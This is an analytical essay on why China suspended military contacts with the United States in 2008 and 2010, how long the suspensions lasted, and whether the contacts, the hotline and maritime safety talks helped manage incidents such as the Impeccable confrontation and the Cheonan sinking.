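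Both governments then sent more ships. On March 10 China dispatched its largest fishery patrol vessel, a converted navy ship, to the South China Sea. American newspapers reported the next day that a destroyer, the USS *Chung-Hoon*, was escorting the surveillance ships. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence and a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that the crisis was the most serious of its kind since the EP-3 collision in 2001. On March 12 Obama urged China's visiting foreign minister to support military dialogue to avoid more incidents.

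More incidents followed anyway. In May, Chinese fishing vessels again confronted the *Victorious* in the Yellow Sea. In June, a Chinese submarine struck a sonar array that the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was towing off the Philippines.

The collision with the sonar array could have been an accident, but better military contacts would hardly have prevented it, because submarines depend on concealment and navies do not tell each other where theirs are. The March harassment was clearly deliberate. It required the Chinese navy and several civilian agencies to coordinate, and it targeted a kind of surveillance that China had opposed for years. American officials could have explained their position more clearly, but the Chinese already understood it.

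The talks at least gave the Americans a chance to raise their complaints. At the Defense Consultative Talks in Beijing on June 23–24, 2009, the two sides agreed to hold a special meeting under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which covers safety at sea. When they met in August, the Chinese delegation objected to American surveillance. The Americans emphasized safety and their right to operate in international waters, and neither side changed its position.

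The evidence from 2010 is mixed on whether the suspension made encounters more dangerous. In August the Pentagon told Congress that it had not seen fishing vessels resume their harassment of spring 2009, although the suspension had by then lasted more than six months. But Chinese fighters made what the Pentagon, in its 2011 report, called "unusually close intercepts" of American military aircraft.

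### The *Cheonan* crisis

The *Cheonan* crisis was a different kind of test, because it began with an attack by a third country. On March 26, 2010, North Korea sank the South Korean naval ship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. The United States is South Korea's ally and China is North Korea's main supporter, so American and Chinese officers had good reason to talk.

The 2010 suspension prevented some senior meetings but did not end contact between the two militaries. Gates could not raise the sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan in Beijing in June, and neither Mullen nor Chen made a visit. But Willard and Gregson met Ma in Beijing five days after South Korea blamed North Korea for the sinking, and Gates and Ma were both in Singapore less than two weeks after that. Diplomats also continued to meet, and Washington was still able to explain its position.

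The next dispute was over the American and South Korean response. On July 1 Ma publicly opposed joint naval exercises that the two allies were expected to hold in the Yellow Sea, between Korea and China. A week later the Chinese Foreign Ministry, which had previously expressed "concern", also declared its opposition. China objected especially to the participation of the aircraft carrier USS *George Washington*, because it did not want an American carrier near its coast, whatever the purpose. On July 20 Washington and Seoul formally announced exercises in the seas on both sides of South Korea, which they described as a response to North Korea.

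A second North Korean attack, which came as military contacts were resuming, allows a rough comparison. On November 23, North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island, killing two South Korean marines and two civilians. The *George Washington* exercised in the Yellow Sea five days later, and this time the PLA was relatively quiet in public. Gates later said China had helped restrain North Korea at the end of the year.

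Factors other than renewed contacts could explain why the Chinese military was calmer. Hu was preparing for a state visit to Washington in January 2011, which gave China a reason to avoid a quarrel. North Korea had also killed civilians this time, so China may have found it harder to object to the allied response. China's generals were saying less about the waters near its coast, but its position had not changed much. Its Foreign Ministry still opposed any military activity in China's exclusive economic zone without permission.

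### The hotline

The Defense Telephone Link was supposed to help in crises like these. After its first operational use, for earthquake relief in May 2008, Mullen called it "a very positive step forward" (Garamone 2008, *Mullen Cites Value of Hotline, Military Contacts With China*). The line existed during both suspensions, and Kan does not record China disconnecting it or announcing that it would stop answering.

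The defense telephone link was of little use in practice. Gates told reporters on March 18, 2009, that he had not used it during the *Impeccable* confrontation, the obvious occasion for a call. Kan does not report that China refused to answer, so it is unclear whether a call would have worked. She also records no call about the *Cheonan*. When Chen Bingde visited Washington in May 2011, he promised that the PLA would use the link, which suggests that the Americans had not been able to rely on it until then. Even so, Mullen said in Beijing that July that he wished he could "pick up the phone" in a crisis.

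The Obama administration later began to use the hotline for routine conversations too. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel spoke by phone with China's defense minister in April 2013, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs called his Chinese counterpart that March and May. Regular use might make calls less unusual and China more likely to answer. But China can accept a scheduled conversation much more easily than an unexpected call after a collision, when its officers may not know the facts or have permission to discuss them.

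### The lesson of the EP-3 collision

The events of 2001 are a reason to doubt that suspensions were the main obstacle to communication, because China had not suspended contacts at the time. In 2000 the American defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had both visited China, and the two sides had held two rounds of the DCT. The MMCA had been in force for three years. In July 2000 Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official who generally criticized the exchanges, had called it a successful way of building confidence.

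The US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, also had unusually good military connections. He had visited China in December 1997 as commander of US forces in the Pacific. When a Chinese naval officer asked him what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996, he replied, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." An American officer who wrote an article about the trip concluded that its most important result might be that Prueher now had the number.

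After the collision on April 1, 2001, the EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where the PLA detained its 24 crew members for 11 days. Even Prueher, the US ambassador, could not get the Foreign Ministry or the PLA to take his calls.

Prueher had the right phone numbers, and some of the people he was calling knew him. They may have had no instructions, or their superiors may have wanted to settle China's position before anyone spoke to the Americans. A hotline solves neither problem, because the other side still has to decide to answer, and the person who answers needs the authority to say something useful.

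### Whether contact prevents accidents

Military contacts could help crews avoid collisions, by establishing rules and familiar radio procedures, and help leaders control a crisis after a collision. Both benefits depend on the two sides wanting much the same thing.

Kan's evidence suggests that the two countries often had different aims. The United States wanted to operate safely near China, while China wanted it to operate farther away. At the MMCA meeting in October 2010, the Americans complained about unsafe behavior by Chinese ships and aircraft. The Chinese officers denied that a collision could be an accident. In their view, American surveillance created the risk, so the United States would be at fault for any collision. An agreement on safer encounters would have made that surveillance easier to continue.

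This disagreement came up directly after the *Impeccable* incident. Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral, proposed an agreement like the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea. He thought it could oblige China's top leaders to accept rules and provide a way to ease tensions when they rose. Schriver replied that the MMCA already was such an agreement in all but name, and that it had accomplished little because China was more interested in stopping American reconnaissance.

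Kurt Campbell, a former assistant secretary of state, argued in 2014 that China deters opponents partly by leaving them uncertain about its forces, and so sees closer familiarity between the two militaries as a disadvantage. If he is right, China benefited from the uncertainty that American officials hoped to reduce. This would help explain why the MMCA worked so poorly even when China had not suspended contacts. No full meeting took place under it in 2011, for example, although contacts were fairly active that year.

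The Chinese navy chose when to communicate with American ships. In February 2011 the commander of the US Seventh Fleet said that Chinese ships ignored calls from American ships in Asia, even though they had answered such calls in the Gulf of Aden. Both navies were protecting merchant ships from pirates in the Gulf, but off its own coast the Chinese navy was trying to discourage an American presence.

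There are still two good arguments for keeping contacts open. First, not all of China's leaders dismissed the danger of an accident. In December 2010 General Liang acknowledged that one could cause military tension, and compared it to a gun going off while being cleaned. Second, neither suspension coincided with a fatal collision between American and Chinese forces, so the record cannot show how much harder a real emergency would have been to manage while China was refusing senior meetings.

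Contacts may also produce results slowly. In 2012 China's navy blocked a code of conduct for unplanned encounters at sea that more than a dozen Pacific navies were considering, but it approved a version in April 2014 after further discussion. The commander of US forces in the Pacific had already said in 2013 that the two militaries were behaving more professionally around each other. Such progress takes years of meetings, and repeated suspensions could well delay it. The progress is also limited. In August 2014, soon after Chinese ships first took part in a large American-led exercise near Hawaii, Chinese forces dangerously confronted a US Navy P-8 patrol plane over the South China Sea.

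## How long the suspensions lasted and how they ended

China never announced the end of either suspension. It resumed military contacts a few at a time, and officials in both countries declared them restored on several dates. The 2008 suspension lasted about five months if it ended with the first policy talks, or almost thirteen months if it ended with the first visit to the United States by a senior Chinese commander. By similar measures, the 2010 suspension lasted between eight and eleven months.

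### The length by different measures

The days in the table are counted from each notification to Congress. China responded to the 2008 package within three days and to the 2010 package within one day, so counting from its responses would hardly change the figures.

| Notification | Event taken as the end | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2008 | Third DPCT, Beijing | February 27, 2009 | 147 |
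| October 3, 2008 | Obama and Hu meet in London | April 1, 2009 | 180 |
| October 3, 2008 | Tenth DCT, Beijing | June 23, 2009 | 263 |
| October 3, 2008 | General Xu Caihou's visit to the United States | October 24, 2009 | 386 |
| January 29, 2010 | Working talks, Beijing | September 27, 2010 | 241 |
| January 29, 2010 | Gates and Liang meet in Hanoi | October 11, 2010 | 255 |
| January 29, 2010 | Annual MMCA meeting, Honolulu | October 14, 2010 | 258 |
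| January 29, 2010 | Eleventh DCT, Washington | December 10, 2010 | 315 |
| January 29, 2010 | Gates arrives in Beijing | January 9, 2011 | 345 |

Whether the 2008 or the 2010 suspension lasted longer depends on which event marks the end. Major General Qian Lihua led the Chinese side at both the policy talks of February 2009 and the working talks of September 2010, so the two are comparable. Measured to those talks, the 2010 suspension was 94 days longer. Measured to the Defense Consultative Talks, it was 52 days longer. But if a visit by a top defense leader marks a full recovery, the 2010 suspension was 41 days shorter.

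The two suspensions took up much of the 798 days from October 3, 2008, to December 10, 2010. If each ended when policy-level talks resumed, they lasted 147 + 241 = 388 days, or 49% of the period. If each ended with the next Defense Consultative Talks (DCT), they lasted 263 + 315 = 578 days, or 72%.

Both percentages make normal relations between the two militaries look rarer than they were. The 798-day period begins with a suspension and ends with a resumption, so it excludes the better months before and after. Over all 1,096 days from 2008 through 2010, the shares fall to 35% and 53%.

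The DCT are also a poor measure of how long the suspensions lasted because the two sides held them only about once a year. The ninth round took place on December 3, 2007. If the tenth was due exactly a year later, two months after the arms notification, the suspension delayed it by about 200 days rather than 263. By the same reasoning, the eleventh round was about 170 days late. Even these figures may be too high, because almost 18 months passed between the eighth round, in June 2006, and the ninth, and China began refusing contacts over arms sales only in the last few weeks of that period.

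The policy talks of February 2009 were not late by an annual standard, since the previous round took place in the last week of February 2008. However, China Daily reported that the two sides had put off this dialogue in November because of the arms sale (Cui (2009), in *China, US to restart military dialogue in Feb*). Some contacts continued during both suspensions, so none of these figures measures a period without contact.

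### December 2008: a request and a refusal

The United States made the first attempt to end the 2008 suspension. David Sedney of the Pentagon arrived in Beijing on December 17, which was 75 days after the notification, to ask China to resume exchanges. He met Major General Chen Xiaogong, an assistant chief of the PLA's general staff, and left two days later without an agreement.

George W. Bush had about a month left in office. China probably saw little point in restoring contacts with his departing officials when it could wait and use the gesture to start relations with Barack Obama on good terms. If so, the change of administration lengthened the suspension by a couple of months, regardless of what China thought of the arms sale.

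### February to July 2009: one resumption, announced repeatedly

Before his inauguration, Obama telephoned Hu to say that he wanted a constructive relationship. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton included Beijing in her first foreign trip, and she and her hosts agreed that the two countries should sustain military exchanges. The PLA had already invited the Americans to hold the DPCT in Beijing on February 27–28, according to a Pentagon spokesman, who called the invitation "a positive signal" (AFP 2009). Sedney again traveled to China for the talks.

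The two delegation leaders gave very different indications of how soon exchanges would resume. Qian opened the talks by warning that restoring them would take a long time because "not a single obstacle in military ties has been removed so far", according to Solar Daily's *China, US agree to resume key military exchanges*. He expected the United States to take "concrete measures". After 15 hours of discussions, Sedney told reporters that high-level exchanges would resume "very soon". They could both have been right, since Sedney was describing a plan for future meetings and Qian was keeping China free to withhold them.

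Bonnie Glaser (2009), in *A Good Beginning Is Half Way to Success*, one of her quarterly accounts of US–China relations, judged that contacts had only partially resumed because China had refused a full restart. She also cited an article in a Xinhua newspaper, which said that China would not hold the Defense Consultative Talks (DCT) until Washington took the concrete measures. On March 4, Sedney told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, that the two sides had agreed to resume exchanges (Cai (2009), *China-US military contacts gaining momentum*). The commission wrote more cautiously that the February talks had resumed military ties "in part".

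China went ahead with restoring military ties despite two disputes in March. Its ships confronted the *Impeccable*, and the Pentagon published its annual report on Chinese military power, one of the things Qian had complained about in February. A Defense Ministry spokesman said the report would "only add new negative factors" to the restoration of ties.

Obama and Hu first met on April 1, in London, before the G20 summit. The White House's *Statement on Bilateral Meeting with President Hu of China* (2009) says that the two sides "share a commitment to military-to-military relations" and promise to work for their "continued improvement". It uses "resume" for consultations on the spread of weapons, which China had called off along with military visits in October 2008, but does not say that the two sides agreed to resume military exchanges. The next day, though, Foreign Ministry spokesman Qin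 Gang said that the presidents had agreed to resume them (Wang, 2009, *China, US to resume military exchanges*).

In London, Obama accepted an invitation to visit China later that year, and the two presidents agreed to set up the S&ED. Hu's side welcomed a visit by Admiral Gary Roughead, the head of the US Navy, who went to Qingdao later in April for the Chinese navy's sixtieth anniversary. Chinese commentary later treated the meeting as the turning point. Yang (2009), in *China-US military ties gain pace*, credited the presidents' "consensus" in London with restoring momentum to the relationship. This account helped Beijing because it made the resumption a decision by two heads of state, so the PLA did not have to explain why it was resuming contacts when Washington had not removed any of the obstacles.

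The Defense Consultative Talks (DCT) followed on June 23–24 in Beijing, where Under Secretary of Defense Michèle Flournoy met General Ma Xiaotian. The United States had hosted the previous round. China had waited almost four months after the policy talks but did not get the concrete measures it had sought. *Laying the Groundwork for Greater Cooperation* (Glaser 2009) reports that the two sides scheduled senior visits for the second half of the year, including some that China had postponed in 2008.

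At the first S&ED, in Washington in July, the two sides announced yet again that they had "resumed" military contacts, and they agreed that General Xu would visit the United States. Flournoy attended with Admiral Keating, the US commander in the Pacific. The PLA was reluctant to take part and sent only Rear Admiral Guan Youfei, deputy director of its Foreign Affairs Office.

### October 2009: the seven-point consensus

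Xu, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, arrived in the United States on October 24 with a delegation of 26 and stayed until November 3. He was the first Chinese military leader of his rank to visit since Obama took office. He met Defense Secretary Robert Gates at the Pentagon and visited several bases, including the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. No PLA delegation had visited the headquarters before. The PLA had asked for Xu to meet the president, so Obama briefly joined Xu's meeting with the deputy national security adviser, staying for ten minutes.

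Gates and Xu agreed on seven points, which Kan lists:

- Gates, Admiral Michael Mullen and General Chen Bingde would exchange visits in 2010.
- The two militaries would hold a maritime search-and-rescue exercise and other exchanges on humanitarian aid and disaster relief.
- They would cooperate in military medicine.
- Their individual services, such as the two armies, would have more exchanges.
- So would junior and mid-grade officers.
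- They would promote cultural and sports exchanges.
- They would reinvigorate their existing arrangements for maritime safety.

This program of activities had no rule about when either side could call them off. Gates had wanted more, and his press secretary said he told Xu in their meeting that the "on-again, off-again cycle" had to end (Garamone (2009), in *Gates Asks Xu to Help Break 'On-Again, Off-Again' Cycle*). Xu named four American "obstacles" that China saw as the causes of the cycle, all of which the two sides left unresolved: arms sales to Taiwan, operations in China's exclusive economic zone, the Pentagon's reports on the PLA, and the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000, which limits what American officers may show Chinese visitors.

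In a joint statement in Beijing in November, Obama and Hu praised Xu's visit, promised more frequent exchanges and said that preparations would begin for the visits by Chen, Gates and Mullen (Beijing Review (2009)). At the DPCT in Honolulu in December, Qian's delegation briefed the Americans on China's military modernization.

Obama's notification to Congress on January 29, 2010, came 97 days after Xu's arrival. If Xu's visit marked the end of the 2008 suspension, normal relations between the two militaries had lasted about three months. In that case, the consensus settled little and mainly listed things China could withhold.

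### September to December 2010: contacts resume in steps

In 2010 the Americans again pressed for a resumption. Militarist Monitor's *Will Renewed US-China Military Ties Relax Regional Tensions?* reports that China "disinvited" Gates twice that year, including when he tried to visit in June. The first sign of a change came in early September, when Chinese media quoted Ma speaking positively about military relations. The Pentagon did not want to look too eager, and its spokesman said on September 9 that Gates was not interested in "engagement for the sake of engagement".

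The United States sent Michael Schiffer, who had taken over Sedney's responsibilities for East Asia, to meet Qian in Beijing on September 27–28. Qian complained about American exercises with South Korea in the Yellow Sea and about US policy in the South China Sea. The PLA would describe the meeting only as "working-level" talks, which let it start talking again without announcing that the DPCT had resumed. The two sides also agreed to restore the DCT, according to *U.S., China Talks Make ‘Step Forward,’ Pentagon Official Says* (2010).

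On October 11 Gates met China's defense minister, General Liang Guanglie, in Hanoi, where both were attending a conference of Asian and Pacific defense ministers. China had sent a deputy chief of staff to Singapore in June, so the minister's presence was a concession. Because they met in Hanoi, neither man had to travel to the other's capital, and China did not have to host Gates before it was ready. The conversation lasted half an hour according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Defense chief meets with Chinese counterpart* (2010), and 50 minutes according to Glaser's *Friction and Cooperation in Run-up to Hu's US Visit* (2011). Glaser called the meeting the first substantive sign that military relations were resuming.

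Liang formally invited Gates to China early in the new year, and Gates accepted. China Daily said the invitation had ended the "impasse" (Li (2010), in *US defense chief to visit China*). But the two governments had not moved any closer on arms sales. China still identified the sales as the main hurdle to better military relations, according to AFP's *US China clash over Taiwan as defence talks resume* (2010). Gates replied that arms sales were "fundamentally a political decision" and that any discussion of them belonged "at the political level" (Radio Free Asia's *Landmark Talks Held*).

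The Pentagon's argument was sensible because it gave China's officers a reason to talk to American officers without accepting the sales. It was less persuasive as an argument against suspensions, because Beijing did not dispute that arms sales were political and was using military contacts to object to them for that reason.

Three days later the annual MMCA meeting opened in Honolulu. China sent only naval officers, although the American delegation represented all the services and had complaints about Chinese aircraft as well as ships. The delegations disagreed about American surveillance, as usual, but agreed to hold search-and-rescue exchanges, which were already part of the seven-point consensus.

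Ma came to Washington for the DCT on December 10. Garamone (2010) reported in *Pentagon Talks Advance U.S.-China Military Ties* that Flournoy said the talks had really restarted the military relationship. The Chinese side reaffirmed the seven points and its invitation to Gates. It also accepted American briefings on nuclear policy, missile defense and space, although in May it had turned down a similar offer that included the nuclear review.

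The talks took place 17 days after North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island. Earlier that month, Mullen had publicly accused China of giving "tacit approval" to North Korea's belligerence. China could easily have postponed Ma's trip over this, but it seems to have wanted the resumption to go ahead, most likely because of the approaching state visit.

### Hu's state visit as a deadline

Hu was due at the White House on January 19, 2011. In Hanoi, Guan told reporters that the trip would become "the top priority of bilateral relations in the near future". Later that October, Clinton met State Councilor Dai Bingguo, a senior foreign policy official, on the Chinese island of Hainan. They promised to stay in close touch to "create a favorable atmosphere" for Hu's visit.

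The Carnegie Endowment (2011) described the resumption of military relations as one of several gestures China made before Hu's visit. China restored these relations "step by step" over three months, made promises about market access and intellectual property, and prepared trade deals nominally worth more than $50 billion. Hostile public comments by Chinese generals almost disappeared from the media. The non-military gestures suggest that the political leadership was clearing away problems before the visit, rather than that officers had decided the suspension had lasted long enough.

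The order of the visits fits this explanation. Lobe (2010) reported on October 8, citing American officials, that Gates would go to Beijing shortly after Hu's trip to Washington. Gates instead went first, on January 9–12, a week before Hu reached the White House. Kan writes that China invited him partly to improve the atmosphere for Hu's visit.

Gates met Liang, Xu, Hu and Xi Jinping, who was then vice president and had just joined Xu as a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. He also met the commander of China's nuclear missile force. He said he wanted a military relationship that would not stop and start with political shifts, and he reported that the Chinese agreed (U.S. Air Force's *Gates*).

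The two sides reached fairly modest agreements. They set up a working group to write a framework for military contacts. They also planned joint exercises in search and rescue, disaster relief and counter-piracy, and began preparing for the visits by Mullen and Chen. Gates proposed a strategic dialogue on nuclear weapons, missile defense, space and cybersecurity, which Liang promised only to "study".

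During the visit, China tested a new fighter, the J-20. Gates asked Hu about the flight. By Gates's account, Hu seemed surprised to hear of it and assured him that it had nothing to do with his visit. The test did not interrupt the program, and neither side had much reason to let it with the state visit a week away.

No such deadline is obvious in 2009, although several stages of the recovery came close to high-level meetings. The February talks followed Clinton's trip by a week, and Xu left the United States about two weeks before Obama arrived in China. But there were so many high-level meetings that year that almost any military contact would have fallen near one. The case for a deadline is much stronger in 2010, when China refused to receive Gates for most of the year and then invited him for the month of Hu's visit.

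### What Washington paid

China resumed contacts even though the United States had not removed most of the specific obstacles China had asked it to remove. The clearest case is Taiwan. In February 2009 Sedney said he did not think anything had changed about the planned arms sales. *China, U.S. Resume Mil-to-Mil Talks* (Minnick, 2009) reported that while he was in Beijing, an American military delegation was in Taiwan to discuss further arms sales and closer military relations. American ships and aircraft also continued their surveillance near China, and the restrictions in the 2000 defense authorization act stayed in force.

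The annual Pentagon report is a less clear case. In late 2009 Congress changed the law so that the report would also cover cooperation with China. Kan pointed out in 2011 that the Obama administration was late in submitting it in both 2010 and 2011. Xu listed the report among his four obstacles in October 2009, but Ma and Guan did not include it in the complaints they gave the Americans in May 2010, so Beijing may have been satisfied on this point.

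Still, China probably did not resume contacts in exchange for a concession on the report. It suspended contacts in January 2010, after Congress had changed the law, and had stopped listing the report as an obstacle by May, four months before the working talks. Gates submitted the overdue 2010 edition on August 16, six weeks before Schiffer went to Beijing, so the Pentagon had not withheld it to obtain the meeting.

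Some smaller American gestures did please China, and they required little of the United States. The S&ED's name included "strategic", the word China preferred, where an earlier dialogue's name had used "senior". Xu met Obama for ten minutes and toured Strategic Command, both after contacts had largely resumed.

Hu's state visit was worth much more to Beijing. *U.S., China Get Back to Talking* (Minnick, 2010) quotes a source with close ties to the Pentagon who described the resumption as a "quid pro quo" for the visit. That is one anonymous opinion, and it doesn't specify the bargain. The White House may have made military contacts a condition of the visit, or China may have restored them without being asked because a quarrel between the armed forces would have embarrassed Hu in Washington. In either case, China made the concession by ending its suspension, while the United States offered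 a visit that it also wanted.

The suspensions hurt Washington mainly by making it negotiate for the same things twice. The October 2009 consensus included a trip to China by Gates. China withheld the trip in 2010, then offered it again in Hanoi, where it counted as progress. The December DCT "reaffirmed" the seven points that Gates and Xu had already agreed on. Kan describes a repeated cycle in which the PLA breaks off contacts, then gains leverage by deciding when they resume. The Americans used meetings to restore earlier agreements, and China received some credit for carrying out promises it had already made.

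American officials gave China leverage by showing how much they wanted the contacts. They sent Sedney to Beijing twice and Schiffer once to get exchanges going again, and Gates sought a visit while China was refusing to host him. Kan raises the option of the US military making fewer "eager requests" and concentrating on the safety of its personnel. This might have weakened China's leverage, but it would also have meant fewer meetings, at least for a time, and the Pentagon believed the meetings reduced the risk of miscalculation.

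In a speech on January 6, 2011, three days before Gates arrived in Beijing, Schiffer said that neither side should treat military contacts as a reward or a punishment. China did not adopt that principle, but it went ahead with the visits. Chen came to the United States on May 15, a few days after military and civilian officials held the first Strategic Security Dialogue, which partly answered Gates's January proposal. Mullen reached Beijing on July 9, completing the exchange of visits that Gates and Xu had planned for 2010.

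## Why China suspended military contacts

Chinese officials blamed the repeated breakdowns in military contacts on "obstacles" that only the United States could remove. Americans who had dealt with the PLA suspected other motives. China may have thought that Washington valued the contacts more and would make concessions to keep them, or it may have wanted a way to show anger without doing itself much harm. The PLA and the Pentagon also had different ideas of what military contacts were for, and the PLA may not have wanted many of them.

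### The "obstacles"

General Ma Xiaotian called arms sales to Taiwan the biggest obstacle to military ties when he met Admiral Willard and Assistant Secretary Gregson in Beijing in May 2010. According to Xinhua's *Arms sales to Taiwan 'biggest' obstacle to China-US military ties* (2010), he also complained about American reconnaissance in China's exclusive economic zone and about the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000. General Xu Caihou had listed a fourth obstacle in October 2009, the Pentagon's annual report on the PLA.

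Ma said that the key to resuming contacts was American respect for China's "core interests". According to Lye and Bo, State Councilor Dai Bingguo had defined these in July 2009 as China's basic system and national security, its sovereignty and territorial integrity, and its continued economic and social development. Beijing considers Taiwan a matter of sovereignty, so by this definition any arms sale to the island violated a core interest.

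The defense authorization act that Congress passed in 1999 restricts "inappropriate exposure" of the PLA to certain American military operations. According to Kan, the PLA asked in December 1998 to watch two American divisions train in California, with more access than other countries received. The US Army objected that the PLA would learn to fight better and was unlikely to offer similar access in return. The Pentagon refused in March 1999, shortly before the act passed. Larry Wortzel, the former attaché, wanted to limit contacts to strategic talks. In *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China* (1999), he argued that past contacts had given Chinese officers "broad access" to American warships, exercises and even manuals.

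Only the arms sales match the timing of the suspensions. American surveillance and the 1999 law continued throughout 2009, while military contacts were recovering, and even the *Impeccable* confrontation did not stop the recovery. The U.S. Air Force's *US, Chinese leaders note progress on military ties* reports that Chinese officials still raised arms sales and reconnaissance with Gates in June 2011, after contacts had resumed. China may have resented all four obstacles, but it was evidently willing to hold talks while they remained, and it suspended contacts when Washington announced a large new arms package.

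### The argument in Singapore

Gates challenged the Chinese position in his speech at the Shangri-La Dialogue on June 5, 2010. He said the United States had sold arms to Taiwan for decades while its political and economic cooperation with China flourished, so breaking off military contacts over the sales made "little sense" (Banusiewicz 2010). Gates also pointed to China's military buildup, much of it directed at Taiwan. According to The Hindu, he described the weapons as defensive and spoke of America's "continued opposition to independence for Taiwan". That was stronger than the usual American statement that the United States does not support independence.

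General Ma replied, "We do not regard US arms sales to Taiwan as something normal," according to a news story republished by the Taiwan Tati Cultural and Educational Foundation. *China, US trade barbs over military ties* (Ma Liyao, China Daily, 2010) adds that the general denied China had set up the barrier between the two militaries. He called their cycle of progress and standstill a "curse" that neither side had managed to break. Major General Zhu Chenghu of China's National Defense University told Gates that the Chinese treated Americans as friends while Americans treated the Chinese as enemies. Gates answered that the United States considered China a partner in many areas.

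Gates considered the arms sales a normal part of the relationship because they had gone on for thirty years, but Ma thought China's objections throughout that time showed they were not. Gates's comparison of military contacts with trade was less convincing, because China had good reason to protect its trade with the United States but could do without most of the military visits.

### A cheap protest

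David Finkelstein, who directed China studies at CNA, a research organization that includes the US Navy's Center for Naval Analyses, thought one of the main reasons for the suspensions was that both governments had little to lose. In *The Military Dimensions of U.S.–China Security Cooperation* (2010), he counted at least six occasions since 1989 on which one or both had suspended or cut back military relations. He wrote that both expected to lose almost nothing because their armed forces had no valuable joint projects. Suspending contacts let them express a serious disagreement over defense without endangering trade or diplomacy. The United States had also done this after the Tiananmen killings in 1989 and the EP-3 collision in 2001.

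China had much less to lose by suspending military contacts in 2008 than in the 1980s. During that decade the United States sold the PLA torpedoes, artillery-locating radars and 24 Sikorsky helicopters, and began a program worth more than $500 million to modernize Chinese fighter jets. Washington and Beijing played down their dispute over US arms sales to Taiwan because both feared the Soviet Union. By 2008 the Soviet Union was gone and the PLA could no longer buy American weapons.

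A suspension could also satisfy critics at home. Paal writes that before the January 2010 notification, hardline publications and internet commentators urged Beijing to respond more harshly than it had in the past. They argued that China had grown stronger while the United States was tied down by the financial crisis, two wars, and the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea. Lye and Bo likewise thought that China's leaders had to avoid looking soft. China's legislature, its main political advisory body and its Taiwan Affairs Office joined the two ministries in condemning the sale. In February 2010, the New York Times reported that Jin Canrong, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, had acknowledged that China's show of anger was meant to soothe nationalists in the military and the public.

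The idea that China suspended military contacts to impress nationalists at home fits 2010 better than 2008. China did not announce the 2008 suspension, so it would have done little to impress them. That suspension seems to have been aimed mainly at Washington.

Kurt Campbell, who was responsible for East Asia at the Pentagon in the late 1990s, warned in 2005 that the PLA used suspensions to send messages or to retaliate. He concluded that military ties could only follow the wider relationship, not lead it. Both suspensions largely support his conclusion, although military contacts suffered more than the wider relationship each time.

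The desire to protest explains why China stopped the contacts better than why it waited so long to restore them. By June 2010, China had made its anger about the January arms package clear, yet it still refused to host Gates.

### Leverage

The delay makes more sense if China hoped to get something in return for resuming contacts. Paal reports that a senior Chinese general had called for China to keep the exchanges it valued and cancel those the United States valued. In June 2010 Peng Guangqian, a strategist in Beijing, told China Daily that Washington had made no "concrete moves" on arms sales, so Beijing did not want a thaw.

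American officers had given China some reason to think suspending contacts could work. Randall Schriver, who had managed China policy at the Pentagon in the 1990s, said in 2000 that the exchanges had failed to shape China's behavior and that China had instead shaped the behavior of some "ardent suitors" on the American side. By his account, the secretary of defense had to issue guidelines to control Pacific Command's contacts with the PLA. In 2011 Schriver called for fewer military contacts.

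Gates said in Singapore that interruptions in the military relationship "will not change United States policy toward Taiwan", but he also admitted that there was "a real cost" to losing the contacts. The admission weakened his warning because it confirmed that China was withholding something Washington wanted.

However, China did not consistently follow the general's advice. It continued the talks on missing American servicemen, which mattered a great deal to Congress and the Pentagon. It turned away groups of American war college students, whose visits mattered too little to justify a US concession on Taiwan. Its demands were also too vague to negotiate over. General Ma asked the United States to show "sincerity" about arms sales and reconnaissance, but he did not say what actions would satisfy China.

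China may have been more concerned with discouraging the next arms package. A suspension was unlikely to make Obama withdraw sales he had already sent to Congress, but it might make him hesitate over the new F-16s that Taiwan still wanted. China did not need to specify a penalty for this to work, as long as Washington expected another suspension.

### Trust before contact

In 1999 Finkelstein and John Unangst studied Chinese attitudes to military relations for CNA. According to Kan, they found the two countries' approaches "diametrically opposed". The Pentagon works from the bottom up, starting with specific activities such as a ship visit or a search-and-rescue exercise. It expects these to build understanding and trust, which should then help the two governments settle larger disagreements. The PLA works from the top down, seeking agreement on the larger strategic questions first and expecting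 this to produce enough trust for specific activities.

The study concluded that the PLA's leaders saw the relationship as a "political undertaking for strategic reasons", not as professional business between soldiers. They wanted to learn from the American military, but that was not their main motive. They also suspected the United States of using the contacts for deterrence, intelligence and influence, so revealing their strengths and weaknesses to a much stronger power would have seemed "ludicrous" to them. According to the study, Americans who judged progress by reciprocity, meaning equal access for both sides, were certain to be disappointed.

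Chen Zhou, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, made a similar point in 2011, saying that Western militaries treated transparency as the basis for trust, while the PLA thought trust had to come first. Finkelstein saw the same difference in how the two sides planned visits. Chinese officers coming to the United States cared about whom they would meet, while Americans going to China cared about what they would see. Xu's 2009 request to meet Obama fits this pattern.

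The PLA's view that military contact depends on political agreement helps explain why China would cancel even an uncontroversial disaster-relief exchange over arms sales to Taiwan, because a dispute over sovereignty would then affect all contact. But China and the United States had never agreed about Taiwan, and they still held talks and exchanged visits. The PLA's approach therefore explains the modest level of contact in good years better than it explains the sudden suspensions.

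The approach could also explain the suspensions if China saw each large arms package as breaking an agreement. There is some historical support for this. Finkelstein notes that after the American defense secretary visited China in 1980, military relations made little progress until the two governments addressed Taiwan arms sales in the communiqué of August 1982. A Chinese officer could reasonably see that communiqué as the political agreement the contacts depended on, and a $6 billion package as a breach of it.

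### The PLA's own interests

Gates suggested that the resistance came from the PLA. On June 3, 2010, two days before his speech, he told reporters that the PLA was "significantly less interested in developing this relationship than the political leadership", according to Banusiewicz's report for the Pentagon's public affairs office.

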